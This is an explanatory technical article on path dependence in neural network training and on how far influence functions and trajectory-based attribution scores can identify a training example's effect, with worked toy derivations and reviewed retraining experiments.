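# Path dependence in training and the reliability of local counterfactual explanations

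## What path dependence is and what a local counterfactual explanation claims

A neural network gets its behaviour from training, in which a program runs the network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers, many thousands of times. The result depends on the examples, but it can also depend on accidents of the process, such as the random numbers the network started with, the order in which the examples arrived, or something the network happened to learn early. This sensitivity to accidents is called path dependence. It matters for methods that explain a model's behaviour by tracing it to particular training examples, because many of them use only the finished network, or one recorded training run, to estimate how a slightly different training set would have changed the result.

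Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, give a clear example. They trained small language models to turn English statements into questions, so that "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce the correct question for every such example in the training data. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different results only for statements such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the main-clause rule turns into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the first-auxiliary rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training data included no examples of turning such statements into questions, but it did include 50,000 statements for the model to copy, and the researchers varied how many of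 these had a structure that favours one rule or the other.

They repeated each training 50 times with different random choices. The models all ended up about equally good on familiar sentences. But where the data mixed the two kinds of statement, the runs that settled down scored either close to 100% or close to 0% on the unfamiliar questions. Same data, same error in training, opposite grammar. (Other runs never settled, and their scores on the unfamiliar questions kept swinging as training went on.)

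A few terms make it possible to say what differed between such runs. A network is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, that gives how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. A training step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient on them and moves every weight a little way downhill:

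θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

θₜ denotes the weights after t steps, gₜ the gradient on the current batch, and η the step size. The gradient depends on the current weights, so the same example changes the network differently at step 100 and at step 100,000. This is why the path taken during training can affect the final network.

The starting weights are random, and the data order, the sequence in which examples enter the batches, usually is too. The program generates these random choices from a number called the seed, so reusing the seed repeats the run. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run. Qin and colleagues saved one every 2,000 steps in runs of 300,000 steps. If one pictures the weights as a position on a map and the loss as the height of the ground, a basin is a connected stretch of low ground where training settles. Two runs can reach equally low loss in different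 basins.

### What can depend on the path

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training, including how learning proceeds from step to step. This definition covers even the case where two laboratories implement the same recipe slightly differently. A narrower definition keeps the dataset and recipe fixed and lets only the starting weights, the data order and early events in training vary. The narrower definition is the one that matters for attribution, which tries to separate the effects of the data from the effects of everything else.

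Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes. With maximum path dependence, the outcome depends on which internal mechanisms the network builds early. These differ from run to run, and the network never discards them, so inspecting a model halfway through training is a good way to predict what the finished model will be like. With minimum path dependence, every run ends in much the same place, and late training often replaces early mechanisms. Hebbar and Hubinger stayed agnostic about which extreme real training resembles, though the answer affects, among other things, arguments about how likely training is to produce a deceptive model. They also noticed that a single scale doesn't distinguish how well a model's own midpoint predicts its end from how well another run predicts it. In the question-forming experiment, once a run had settled, its own checkpoints predicted its grammar well, but another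 seed's finished model predicted it poorly.

Path dependence is defined by differences in behaviour, so different weights alone do not meet the definition. The weights nearly always vary between training runs, but much of that variation has no effect on the outputs. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged.

Behaviour on familiar inputs, meaning new examples of the same kind as the training data, tends to vary little between training runs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five language models with 300 million weights each, differing only in their starting weights, finished with losses whose standard deviation was only 0.0076. The standard deviation was 0.0072 for five models that differed only in data order, and 0.0082 for five that differed in both. Either source of randomness alone therefore produces most of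 the spread.

Training runs can diverge on unfamiliar inputs. In an early and much-cited demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen further trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On a simple trap, such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies that the lawyer visited the doctor, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues later found that sorting these 100 models by how well they avoid such traps gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by basin. In this case, at least, differences in the weights corresponded to differences in behavior.

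Data order alone can change how well a model handles unfamiliar data. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), runs began from identical pretrained weights and differed only in how the program batched the images. In two of the set-ups, all but one or two seeds did well on all three unfamiliar image sets, and the exceptions did much worse. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) varied starting weights and data order separately in 270 small models that classify strings of parentheses. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, but changing only the weights or only the order could shift accuracy on unfamiliar strings by more than 90 percentage points. The two factors mattered about equally.

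The parenthesis models may also show how a rule learned early in training can persist after it stops being useful. Some one-layer models classified unfamiliar strings by the first symbol alone, a rule that would have failed on the familiar ones. Many other one-layer models appeared to use the same rule for a time during training and then drop it. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the network learned to suppress it only on the training data. This hypothesis fits their finding that the rule survived only in models trained without weight decay, a standard penalty that shrinks weights the network does not need.

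### What an attribution score claims

Training data attribution is the practice of giving each training example a score for its effect on some chosen behaviour of the model, such as its loss on one test question. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, state the usual target: the influence of an example is the difference between the behaviour of the model trained with it and the behaviour of the model trained without it. To measure this directly one would have to retrain for every example, which is rarely affordable, so most methods estimate it from derivatives. The result is a local counterfactual explanation. It is counterfactual because it concerns training data that was never used, and local because a derivative describes only small changes. ("Counterfactual explanation" is also the name of a different technique, which changes a model's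 input, and not its training data, to see what would alter the output.)

Some scores are calculated from the recorded training steps. A final-parameter score uses only the finished weights. It estimates how much the behaviour would have differed if a training example had counted for slightly less in the loss, which would have slightly moved the nearby minimum. Influence functions, the standard version, calculate the size of that shift from the gradient and curvature at the finished weights. They do not use the starting weights, the data order or earlier checkpoints.

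Reading such a score as a causal claim requires two further assumptions. The first is that the effect of giving an example slightly less weight predicts the effect of removing it. The second is that training without the example would have ended at the minimum near the finished model. The second assumption is safe if the loss landscape has only one valley, but the landscape for the question-forming models had at least two.

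### Three questions about one training example

People who ask what a training example did to a model may have any of three things in mind.

The retraining question is what would happen, on average, if one trained new models from scratch without the example. The replay question is what this particular run would have produced without it, given the same starting weights and the same order for everything else. The sensitivity question is how much the finished model would change now if further training included the example or left it out.

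Suppose that half of all seeds produce the main-clause rule and half the first-verb rule, and that removing a certain batch of statements changes the split to 40 and 60 percent. The answer to the retraining question is then that average accuracy on unfamiliar questions falls by ten points, but hardly any individual model changes by that amount. If a single run replayed without the batch settles on a rule at all, it either keeps its original rule, leaving its accuracy unchanged, or switches to the other, changing its accuracy by about 100 points. Someone trying to explain one particular model wants to know which of these would happen to it.

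Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) put the same point in a formula in *MAGIC*. When training is random, the expected squared error of any prediction about a retrained model is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome plus the variance of the outcome across seeds. Better attribution can shrink only the first term. In the invented example, at even odds, the second corresponds to a standard deviation of 50 points. *MAGIC* therefore fixes the starting weights and the data order, which makes the variance zero and gives the replay question an exact answer. Averaging replay answers over many seeds also answers the retraining question, but that average does not determine what any one run would have done.

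The average may be the wrong summary even for the retraining question. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat training as drawing one model from a distribution and study how the whole distribution changes. In a toy curve-fitting task, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more between runs.

Which question one can hope to answer depends on what one has access to. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access, all of which assume that the training data is available. The questions correspond to these levels roughly as follows.

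| Question | What would settle it | Level of access | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Train many new models with and without the example | Training algorithm available | The training procedure |
| Replay | Repeat the run, same weights and order, without the example | Checkpoints available, which allow an estimate | This training run |
| Sensitivity | Train the finished model further, with and without the example | Final model only | The finished weights |

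The match is inexact in one respect, since an exact replay needs the training algorithm as well as the record of the run. The bottom row describes the usual position of an outsider, such as someone who downloads a model with public weights. Wei and colleagues point out that it is unclear how someone in this position could "go back in time" to find what an example contributed, and they propose measuring sensitivity instead. As their standard, they train the finished model further on the full data, separately do the same without the example, and average the difference over random data orders. Taking the difference matters because most models have not fully converged, so more training would change them even if no example were removed. They also show that several common scores, including influence functions, approximate this procedure.

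In the June 2026 position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue that work on attribution commonly conflates methods that reshuffle the data and retrain with methods that hold the actual run fixed. They write that data seen late in training has more influence, so the answer depends on what is held fixed. They cite three sources for the conflation but do not survey the field, so it is unclear how common it is. However, Wei and colleagues made a similar complaint two years earlier about work that fails to distinguish between settings.

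The complaint is part of a larger argument by Biderman and colleagues that AI research mostly studies finished models and patches their faults, when it should study the training that produced them. The aim would be first to predict outcomes, then to intervene in runs that go wrong, and then to design runs that go right. They accept that patches are often necessary in the short term. Their remark about seeds bears most directly on attribution. Researchers who average over seeds treat anything specific to one seed as noise, usually without saying so. This is reasonable for the retraining question, but it discards the information needed to answer the replay question.

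Confusing two questions is a different error from answering one of them inaccurately, and an experiment by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, separates the two. They used a simple image classifier whose loss has exactly one lowest point, which ruled out the kind of path dependence that splits runs between basins. They ranked training examples by the effect of a single extra training step and, separately, by the effect of a tiny reweighting followed by a return to the lowest point. The two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Even the sensitivity question is therefore incomplete until it specifies how much further training is meant. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) adds a harder case, in which the model's own behaviour generates its later training data, so removing one example changes the examples that follow.

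Data order and early events can matter only to questions about the past, because the sensitivity question takes the finished weights as given. Two runs that reached the same weights by different routes would get the same final-parameter scores. A score can therefore be right about sensitivity but wrong about origin. For example, a sentence that tipped a run towards one grammar at step 5,000 may now be so easy for the finished model that training on more or less of it would change nothing.

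## Mathematical analysis: what the formulas can and cannot detect

The derivation of the influence function explains why a score can measure sensitivity correctly but still misidentify origin. Two models small enough to work out by hand show what happens when the derivation's assumptions fail.

### Deriving the influence function

Suppose a dataset has N examples, and the training loss L(θ) is the average of their individual losses. Pick one example, write its loss as ℓ(θ), and give it an adjustable weight a. At a = 1 it counts as much as every other example, and at a = 0 it is gone. The training loss becomes

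Lₐ(θ) = L(θ) − (1 − a)/N · ℓ(θ)

Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, but a can vary continuously, so calculus applies. Suppose training has reached weights θ* at a minimum of the loss. The slope there is zero in every direction. If the minimum moves as a changes, the slope must be zero at its new position too:

∇L(θ*) − (1 − a)/N · ∇ℓ(θ*) = 0

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient. By the implicit function theorem, a standard result in calculus, this equation has exactly one solution near the original minimum for every a close to 1, and the solution moves smoothly with a. The theorem requires the Hessian H to have an inverse. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Differentiating the equation with respect to a, at a = 1, gives

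H · dθ*/da + (1/N) · ∇ℓ(θ*) = 0

Solving for dθ*/da gives −(1/N) · H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ*). Removing the example lowers a by 1, so the estimated change in the weights is this quantity with its sign reversed. Multiplying by the gradient of some behaviour f, such as the loss on a test question, turns it into an estimated change in that behaviour:

change in f ≈ (1/N) · ∇f(θ*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(θ*)

The formula is like a force divided by a stiffness. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ*) is the pull that the example still exerts on the final weights, and the Hessian measures how strongly the rest of the data holds them in place. If the example no longer exerts any pull, its score is zero, regardless of its effect earlier in training.

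### What has to be true of the finished model

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so that the gradient at the final weights is zero. Engineers often stop earlier to save computing time or avoid overfitting. If retraining then continues to a true minimum, part of the change comes from the extra training. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) treat this part as a nuisance in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*

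The Hessian must also be invertible, which fails if the loss is flat in some direction. Large networks have many flat or nearly flat directions, and often some in which the loss curves downward. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every entry on the Hessian's diagonal and so raises the curvature in every direction by λ. Removing negative curvature this way may require a large λ. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) examined a ResNet image classifier in which the most negative curvature was about −5, while the regularisation constant was around 0.0001. Many implementations replace the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature, but flat directions remain.

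Damping also changes the quantity that the formula estimates. Bae and colleagues show that it is equivalent to adding a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ*‖² to the loss, where ‖θ − θ*‖ is the distance from the finished weights. The damped formula therefore estimates where the model would go if it had to pay for leaving its present position. (A constant that keeps sampled weights near the finished model has the same role in the method of *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).)

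The derivation above does not assume that the loss has only one minimum, though textbook treatments usually add this as a third assumption. Schioppa and colleagues prove that the formula holds near any local minimum with an invertible Hessian, and Mlodozeniec and colleagues call it a misconception that the loss must be bowl-shaped. But Schioppa and colleagues stress that training from scratch on the altered data is not guaranteed to end at that minimum.

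Retraining from the finished weights (a "warm start") matches the influence formula more closely than retraining from random weights (a "cold start"). Bae and colleagues divide the gap between influence estimates and real retraining into five sources, one of which is the difference between warm and cold starts.

### Following a change through every step

An alternative is to differentiate through the training run itself, a technique called unrolled differentiation. It starts from the update rule for the weights and tracks how each θₜ would respond to a small change in a. Call this sensitivity rₜ. It starts at zero, because the initial weights do not depend on the data. Leaving aside a division by the batch size, the chain rule gives

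rₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ) · rₜ − η · ∇ℓ(θₜ)

The last term appears only when the batch at step t contains the example. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. If the network sees the example only once, at step s, its sensitivity after n more steps is

rₛ₊ₙ₊₁ = −η · (I − ηHₛ₊ₙ) ··· (I − ηHₛ₊₁) · ∇ℓ(θₛ)

Reversing the sign again gives the estimated effect of removing the example. Unlike the influence function, this expression contains the example's gradient at the training step that used it and the curvature at every later step.

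The factors (I − ηH) determine how much of an early nudge remains. With a step size of 0.1, a direction with curvature 2 has a factor of 0.8, so the nudge shrinks by a fifth at each step. A flat direction has a factor of 1, so the nudge stays the same size. A direction with curvature −1, as on a hilltop, has a factor of 1.1, so the nudge grows by a tenth at each step.

Saving every step of a long run takes a lot of storage. The MAGIC method of Ilyas and Engstrom still computes the derivative exactly, while the SOURCE method from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) approximates it from a few checkpoints.

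### A single step that decides the outcome

As an example, suppose a model has one weight, w, and its main loss is (w² − 1)²/4. This loss has two equal minima, at +1 and −1, and a local maximum between them at 0. Its gradient is w³ − w, and its curvature is 3w² − 1. Training starts at w = −0.01, just left of the maximum, so on the main loss alone it ends at −1.

Now let the first step use an extra example, with loss (w − 1)²/2 and a step size of 0.1. The example's gradient at −0.01 is −1.01, so the step moves w up by 0.101 to 0.091, across the hilltop. All later steps use the main loss, and training ends at +1. Removing the example would therefore change the final weight by −2.

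The influence function at w = +1 is exactly 0, because the example's gradient there is 1 − 1 = 0 and dividing it by the curvature of 2 still gives 0. Damping does not change this. Training has converged and the Hessian is invertible, so the formula is correct about this minimum, which would not move if the example counted for less. But it does not follow that training would have reached this minimum anyway.

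Unrolled differentiation uses the early step, and its predictions are good for a while. The sensitivity is 0.101 immediately after that step, and each later step at the same learning rate multiplies it by 1.1 − 0.3w². The table compares the predicted change with the real difference between the two runs.

| Steps since the example | w with the example | w without it | Real change from removal | Predicted change |
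|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | −0.010 | −0.101 | −0.101 |
| 10 | 0.231 | −0.026 | −0.257 | −0.247 |
| 22 | 0.609 | −0.081 | −0.690 | −0.451 |
| 100 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −2.000 | 0.000 |

The run starts near the hilltop, where differences grow. Once it descends into the right-hand valley, each step removes up to a fifth of the remaining sensitivity, and after 100 steps less than a millionth is left. By then the two runs are as far apart as possible.

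The calculation is correct. If the example has weight a, the first step takes w to −0.01 + 0.101a, which is positive when a is greater than about 0.099. Training would therefore still end at +1 if the example's weight were cut by 90%, but below the threshold it ends at −1. The final value of w is constant in a except for a jump at this threshold, and a derivative at a = 1 describes only the constant part. At the threshold, the first step lands exactly on the hilltop at w = 0, and w stays there while its sensitivity to a grows without limit.

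TracIn, a widely used trajectory score, is cruder but would give the example a non-zero score. It adds up the immediate effects of an example's steps and leaves out the factors (I − ηH). Schioppa and colleagues criticise this omission because a change at one step alters all the later ones. Here TracIn predicts a change of −0.101, which has the right sign. But if training had started at −0.5, the extra step would have moved w only to −0.35, and the run would have ended at −1 with or without it. TracIn's estimate in that case is −0.15, which is larger in magnitude than its estimate for the step that had a lasting effect.

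### A weight that the main loss leaves free

Flat directions cause a different problem. Suppose a second weight, w₂, does not appear in the main loss. It starts at 0 and receives one step, at rate 0.1, on the loss (w₂ − 1)²/2. The gradient at 0 is −1, so w₂ moves to 0.1 and stays there because no later step affects it. Removing the step would change the final value by −0.1.

At the finished weights, the example's gradient is 0.1 − 1 = −0.9. The main loss has no curvature in this direction, so the Hessian has no inverse and the formula needs a damping term λ. With the example counted at full weight, the estimated change is −0.9/λ, which is −0.9 for λ = 1 and −90 for λ = 0.01. The correct answer requires λ = 9, but that value cannot be determined from the finished model.

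Another option is to use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the Hessian only in the directions with curvature and drops the rest. *TLXML* (2025), which applies influence functions to models trained across many tasks, takes this approach and notes that a model's final position along a flat direction depends on its initial conditions and the learning algorithm. For w₂, the pseudo-inverse gives 0, which is stable but wrong.

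Unrolled differentiation is exact in this case. The example's step has an immediate effect of 0.1 and every later factor is 1, so the predicted change from removal is −0.1.

The training record can also supply a sensible damping constant. Bae and colleagues derive one from unrolled differentiation by treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant over a stretch of training. Their estimate approaches the undamped influence function in steep directions, and the gradient multiplied by the step size and the number of steps in flat ones. Damping with λ = 1/(step size × number of steps) has nearly the same effect. For the single step on w₂, this means λ = 10, which predicts a change of −0.09. The prediction is slightly off because the formula uses the gradient at the end, −0.9, whereas the training step used a gradient of −1. A good damping constant therefore depends on the step size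 and the number of steps, so someone who has only the final weights must guess it.

### Local in time and local in size

The two examples separate two ways an explanation can be local. It is local in time if it uses only the final weights, and local in size if it describes only infinitesimal changes to the training data. Influence functions are local in both senses. Following the trajectory removes the restriction in time, which is enough to get w₂ right, but the restriction in size remains, so the two-valley example still gets a score of zero.

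Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge this limit in their account of MAGIC. Their method treats the trained model as a function of the weights on the data and extrapolates linearly from the actual dataset. The extrapolation is reliable only if the function is smooth, and they write that many standard training routines are not. For those routines, they say, no method that scores a group of examples by adding up individual scores can succeed, and nearly all known methods do this. They therefore modify the training routine until it is smooth enough.

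*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) defines "metasmoothness", a measure that can test for smoothness with only three training runs. But a test at nearby settings can miss an abrupt change further away. In the two-valley example, runs with the extra example at weights of 1, 0.95 and 0.9 would all end at +1, so the outcome would look perfectly smooth.

How far a straight-line estimate can be trusted in real networks depends on how fast two slightly different runs separate. Schioppa and colleagues prove an upper bound:

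distance between runs ≤ C · ε · S · (1 + exp(2 · A · S))

Here ε is the size of the change to the loss, S is the sum of all step sizes so far, and A and C are constants that depend on how quickly the losses and their gradients vary. The exponential makes the bound pessimistic, so they tested it. Starting from a checkpoint, they gave 16 training examples extra weight and kept the order of the batches fixed. In both a BERT language model and a ResNet image classifier, the distance from the unaltered run did grow exponentially with S, quickly at first and then more slowly. They conclude that influence functions can predict the result of a limited number of further training steps, but not of retraining from scratch.

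Schioppa and colleagues also compared influence scores with the real changes in test loss. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then fell until it fluctuated around zero.

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error of trajectory scores against an exact replay. They left one example out of one update, kept everything else the same, and compared the finished models. Much of the error arose because most trajectory scores assume plain gradient descent, while modern networks are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's steps using a running record of past gradients. After they corrected this mismatch, most of the remaining error came from the straight-line approximation.

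The remaining error increased with the step size. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.79 at a step size of 0.00001 but only 0.21 at 0.001. The error also increased with the number of steps after the altered update, because each step adds a small error. The predictions were therefore least reliable for the earliest examples, the ones we would most want to check for a lasting effect on the path of training.

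Long runs can also make the derivative explode. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million weights on web text and arithmetic, then used MAGIC to differentiate through all 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰ over the whole run, and 44.7% of the scores overflowed the computer's number format. Limiting the growth kept the scores finite, but they hardly predicted the results of retraining. Their linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation between predicted and real changes (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Because the limit alters the derivative, this test does not measure how well the exact derivative would have predicted those results.

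The same method worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues attributed windows of 100 steps, each starting from a saved checkpoint, in a model with 152 million parameters, and the scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. In the two-valley example, the method is also accurate early and fails later. That example can also produce very large derivatives. When the extra example has a weight of 0.1, just above the cliff, the first step leaves w at 0.0001, and the sensitivity climbs to roughly 400 before it shrinks to zero.

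### Treating training as a draw from a distribution

The best defence of influence functions is to use them to predict how the distribution of trained models changes, rather than what happens to one particular model. Mlodozeniec and colleagues take this approach, which they call distributional training data attribution.

Their main theorem connects influence functions to unrolled differentiation without requiring a bowl-shaped loss. If a run trains for long enough and settles at a local minimum, the unrolled sensitivity converges to the influence function (with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse), plus a leftover part in the flat directions. They note that this leftover part may never converge and generally depends on the history of the run. The value of w₂ in the flat-direction example is one such leftover.

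The theorem rests on six assumptions:

- The gradient of the example and the curvature of the loss are bounded and vary smoothly.
- The step sizes shrink over time, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite.
- The weights and the sensitivities stay bounded throughout training.
- At a minimum, the example exerts no pull along the flat directions.
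- At the minima, curvatures may be zero, but those that are not zero cannot be arbitrarily small.
- Near the minima, training without batch noise would settle quickly and uniformly.

These conditions are much weaker than requiring a single minimum, but the third still rules out the exploding derivatives that Lee and colleagues encountered. The analysis also assumes that each batch is drawn independently at random from the same dataset, so it does not cover a curriculum in which some examples appear only at the start, as the extra example does in both toy models.

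Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the theorem on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. As training went on, the correlation between the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation rose to about 90%, and the two agreed more closely when the steps were smaller. Directions in which the training loss is flat hardly mattered for the network's predictions. This is reassuring for ordinary test questions but less so for unfamiliar inputs, because the training data does not constrain those directions and behaviour on other inputs may still depend on them.

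On the same task, unrolled differentiation predicted the distribution of retrained models fairly well, coming closer to it than the original models' distribution did. Variation between seeds may also explain some earlier failures. Removing one example from a large dataset has a tiny effect compared with that variation, so comparing single runs mostly measures noise. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation between predicted and real effects of removing single examples approached 90%.

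On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make a network's outputs vary less between runs, and retraining confirmed that it did. These examples are mostly different from those that shift the average. When they ranked random subsets of the data by each criterion, the top tenths of the two rankings shared only 11% of their members. In a broader comparison, however, every method except unrolled differentiation did poorly at predicting changes in the spread of outcomes, which is how a change in the proportion of runs that reach each basin would often appear.

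### Why the theorem does not cover moves between basins

The convergence theorem establishes that two derivatives agree in the long run. In the two-valley example, both end at zero, but the real effect is −2. The theorem applies separately to each run and the minimum it reaches, and does not describe how many runs would have reached a different minimum. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the new distribution by slightly shifting each trained model's weights. If half of the models have learned one grammar and half the other, these small shifts will normally leave the split unchanged.

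A second, more relevant theorem in the same work replaces training with an idealised process that draws weights from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of a set of weights falls exponentially as its loss rises. In the limit where only the lowest minima have any probability, Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions give the best possible small, smooth shift from the old distribution to the new one. But they assume that the example in question has the same loss at all of these minima. This assumption fails in the two-valley model, where the extra example has a loss of 0 at +1 and 2 at −1.

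Averaging derivatives over many seeds does not solve the problem either. Suppose the starting weight in the two-valley model varies evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. With the extra step, the 61% of runs that start above about −0.111 end at +1. Without it, 50% of runs end there. Removing the step lowers the average final weight from 0.22 to 0, but the unrolled derivative shrinks to zero in practically every run, so the average derivative is also zero. The whole effect comes from the 11% of runs that switch valleys, and finding them requires making the full change and retraining.

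## Retraining tests: whether attribution scores predict the effect of removing data

Researchers usually check an attribution score by removing some of the training data, retraining the model, and comparing the actual change in its behaviour with the change the score predicted. The result depends heavily on where the retraining starts and what it keeps fixed.

### How the test works

The effect of removing a single training example is usually too small to detect against the variation between seeds. Bae and colleagues tested their SOURCE method and several other methods by leaving out one example at a time, and all of them did much worse than in tests that removed more data.

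Most tests therefore remove groups of examples. The standard procedure yields the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Choose a behaviour to predict, usually the model's loss on one test question.
2. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each omitting the same fraction of it.
3. Train a model on each subset and record the behaviour.
4. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the scores of the omitted examples.
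5. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and results, and average it over many test questions.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the predicted and actual effects. Suppose the predicted changes in loss from removing three groups of training data are +0.3, +0.1 and −0.2, and the actual changes are +0.05, +0.02 and −0.01. The LDS is 1, although the predictions are 5 to 20 times too large.

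Adding up individual scores also assumes that examples do not interact. If the training data contains the same sentence twice, removing either copy alone may have almost no effect, while removing both has a large one. The sum of the two individual scores would then be far smaller than the effect of removing both.

Which of the three questions a test addresses depends on where training starts. Fresh training, averaged over many seeds, addresses the retraining question. Replaying the original run addresses the replay question, and continuing from the finished model addresses the sensitivity question. A correctly calculated score can predict the results of continued training well and those of fresh training badly.

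### Final-parameter scores

By 2022, several studies had found that influence functions predicted retraining poorly in neural networks, and one had called the method fragile. Bae and colleagues responded that year by dividing the discrepancy into five parts:

- The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original starting weights and retraining from the finished ones.
- The proximity gap comes from the penalty that damping adds.
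- The non-convergence gap appears when training stopped before it converged.
- The linearisation error comes from approximating a curved response with a straight line.
- The solver error comes from estimating the inverse of the Hessian, which is too large to compute exactly.

They measured each part by how far it moved a network's outputs, on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling. The three gaps accounted for most of the discrepancy in every neural network they tried, and the two errors were usually at least ten times smaller. In logistic regression with a weight penalty, where the loss has a single minimum, all five parts were small. In a two-layer language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest.

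Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. Roughly, this is how the finished model would change if it had to unlearn one example while keeping its weights, and its predictions on the training data, close to their current values. It can be computed by a short extra round of training. The table gives the rank correlation between influence scores and the real change in test loss for five classifiers of handwritten digits.

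| Network | Retraining from the starting weights | Retraining from the finished weights | Unlearning while staying close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

They deleted only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so a correlation between about −0.45 and 0.45 could easily arise by chance. The middle column therefore supports few conclusions, but the contrast between the outer columns is clear. Retraining in the left column began from the same random weights as the original model, so a different starting point cannot explain the failure there.

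Wei and colleagues object that the unlearning question was tailored to resemble influence functions. The high correlations do show that the formula computes what it was derived to compute, and Bae and colleagues found the answer useful for tasks such as spotting mislabelled examples. But the unlearning question starts at the finished weights and penalises any move away from them, so it excludes most of what someone would want to know about a model's origins. Removing more examples increased both the linearisation error and the warm-start gap.

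Predictions also become less accurate as training continues. Schioppa and colleagues found this with BERT when they resumed training from a saved checkpoint while subtracting a hundredth of one example's loss at every step. They did this for 32 training examples, tracked the loss on 16 test examples, and repeated the experiment nine times with different selections. For the ResNet image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was never as high as BERT's and declined steadily. The batches came in the same order throughout, so reshuffled data cannot explain either decline.

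The scores can still help correct mistakes over a limited number of training steps. When a BERT sentiment classifier misjudged a sentence, Schioppa and colleagues found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels and trained the model for up to 50 more steps. This corrected far more mistakes than relabelling random examples from the same class. In the image classifier, the advantage was only about two percentage points. An example that helps correct a mistake did not necessarily cause it, and the experiment did not test whether these examples had caused the mistakes.

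Wei and colleagues tested the sensitivity question most directly. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are proportional, to compare eight final-parameter scores with their further-training standard, averaged over 100 data orders. The models included small networks trained on four tables of data, a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs) and a BERT sentiment classifier.

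The simplest scores multiply the gradient of the training example by the gradient of the test loss and ignore curvature. These first-order scores were among the best at the start of further training, then got worse, because a gradient describes the next step and becomes outdated as the weights change. Influence functions that used curvature more fully held steady or improved with more training, but never matched the first-order scores at their peak. DataInf, which approximates influence functions with less compute, behaved almost exactly like a first-order score.

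All the methods did much worse on the photographs and the text than on the tables. Wei and colleagues concede that for those two models the scores may not resemble the results of further training at all. This is a more serious failure than a poor match with fresh retraining, because final-parameter scores should be best suited to the sensitivity question.

### Scores that follow the training run

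SOURCE, a method from Bae and colleagues, divides training into segments, such as early, middle and late. Within each segment, it averages a training example's gradient and the Hessian over the saved checkpoints and treats both averages as constant. A formula much like the influence function then gives the example's effect at the end of that segment.

The effect must still survive the later segments. SOURCE multiplies it, in each direction of weight space, by

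exp(−step size × number of steps × curvature)

With a step size of 0.1 and a later segment of 100 steps, a direction with curvature 1 keeps less than a ten-thousandth of the effect, while a direction with curvature 0.001 keeps 99% of it. The method can therefore estimate how much of an early effect later training has erased.

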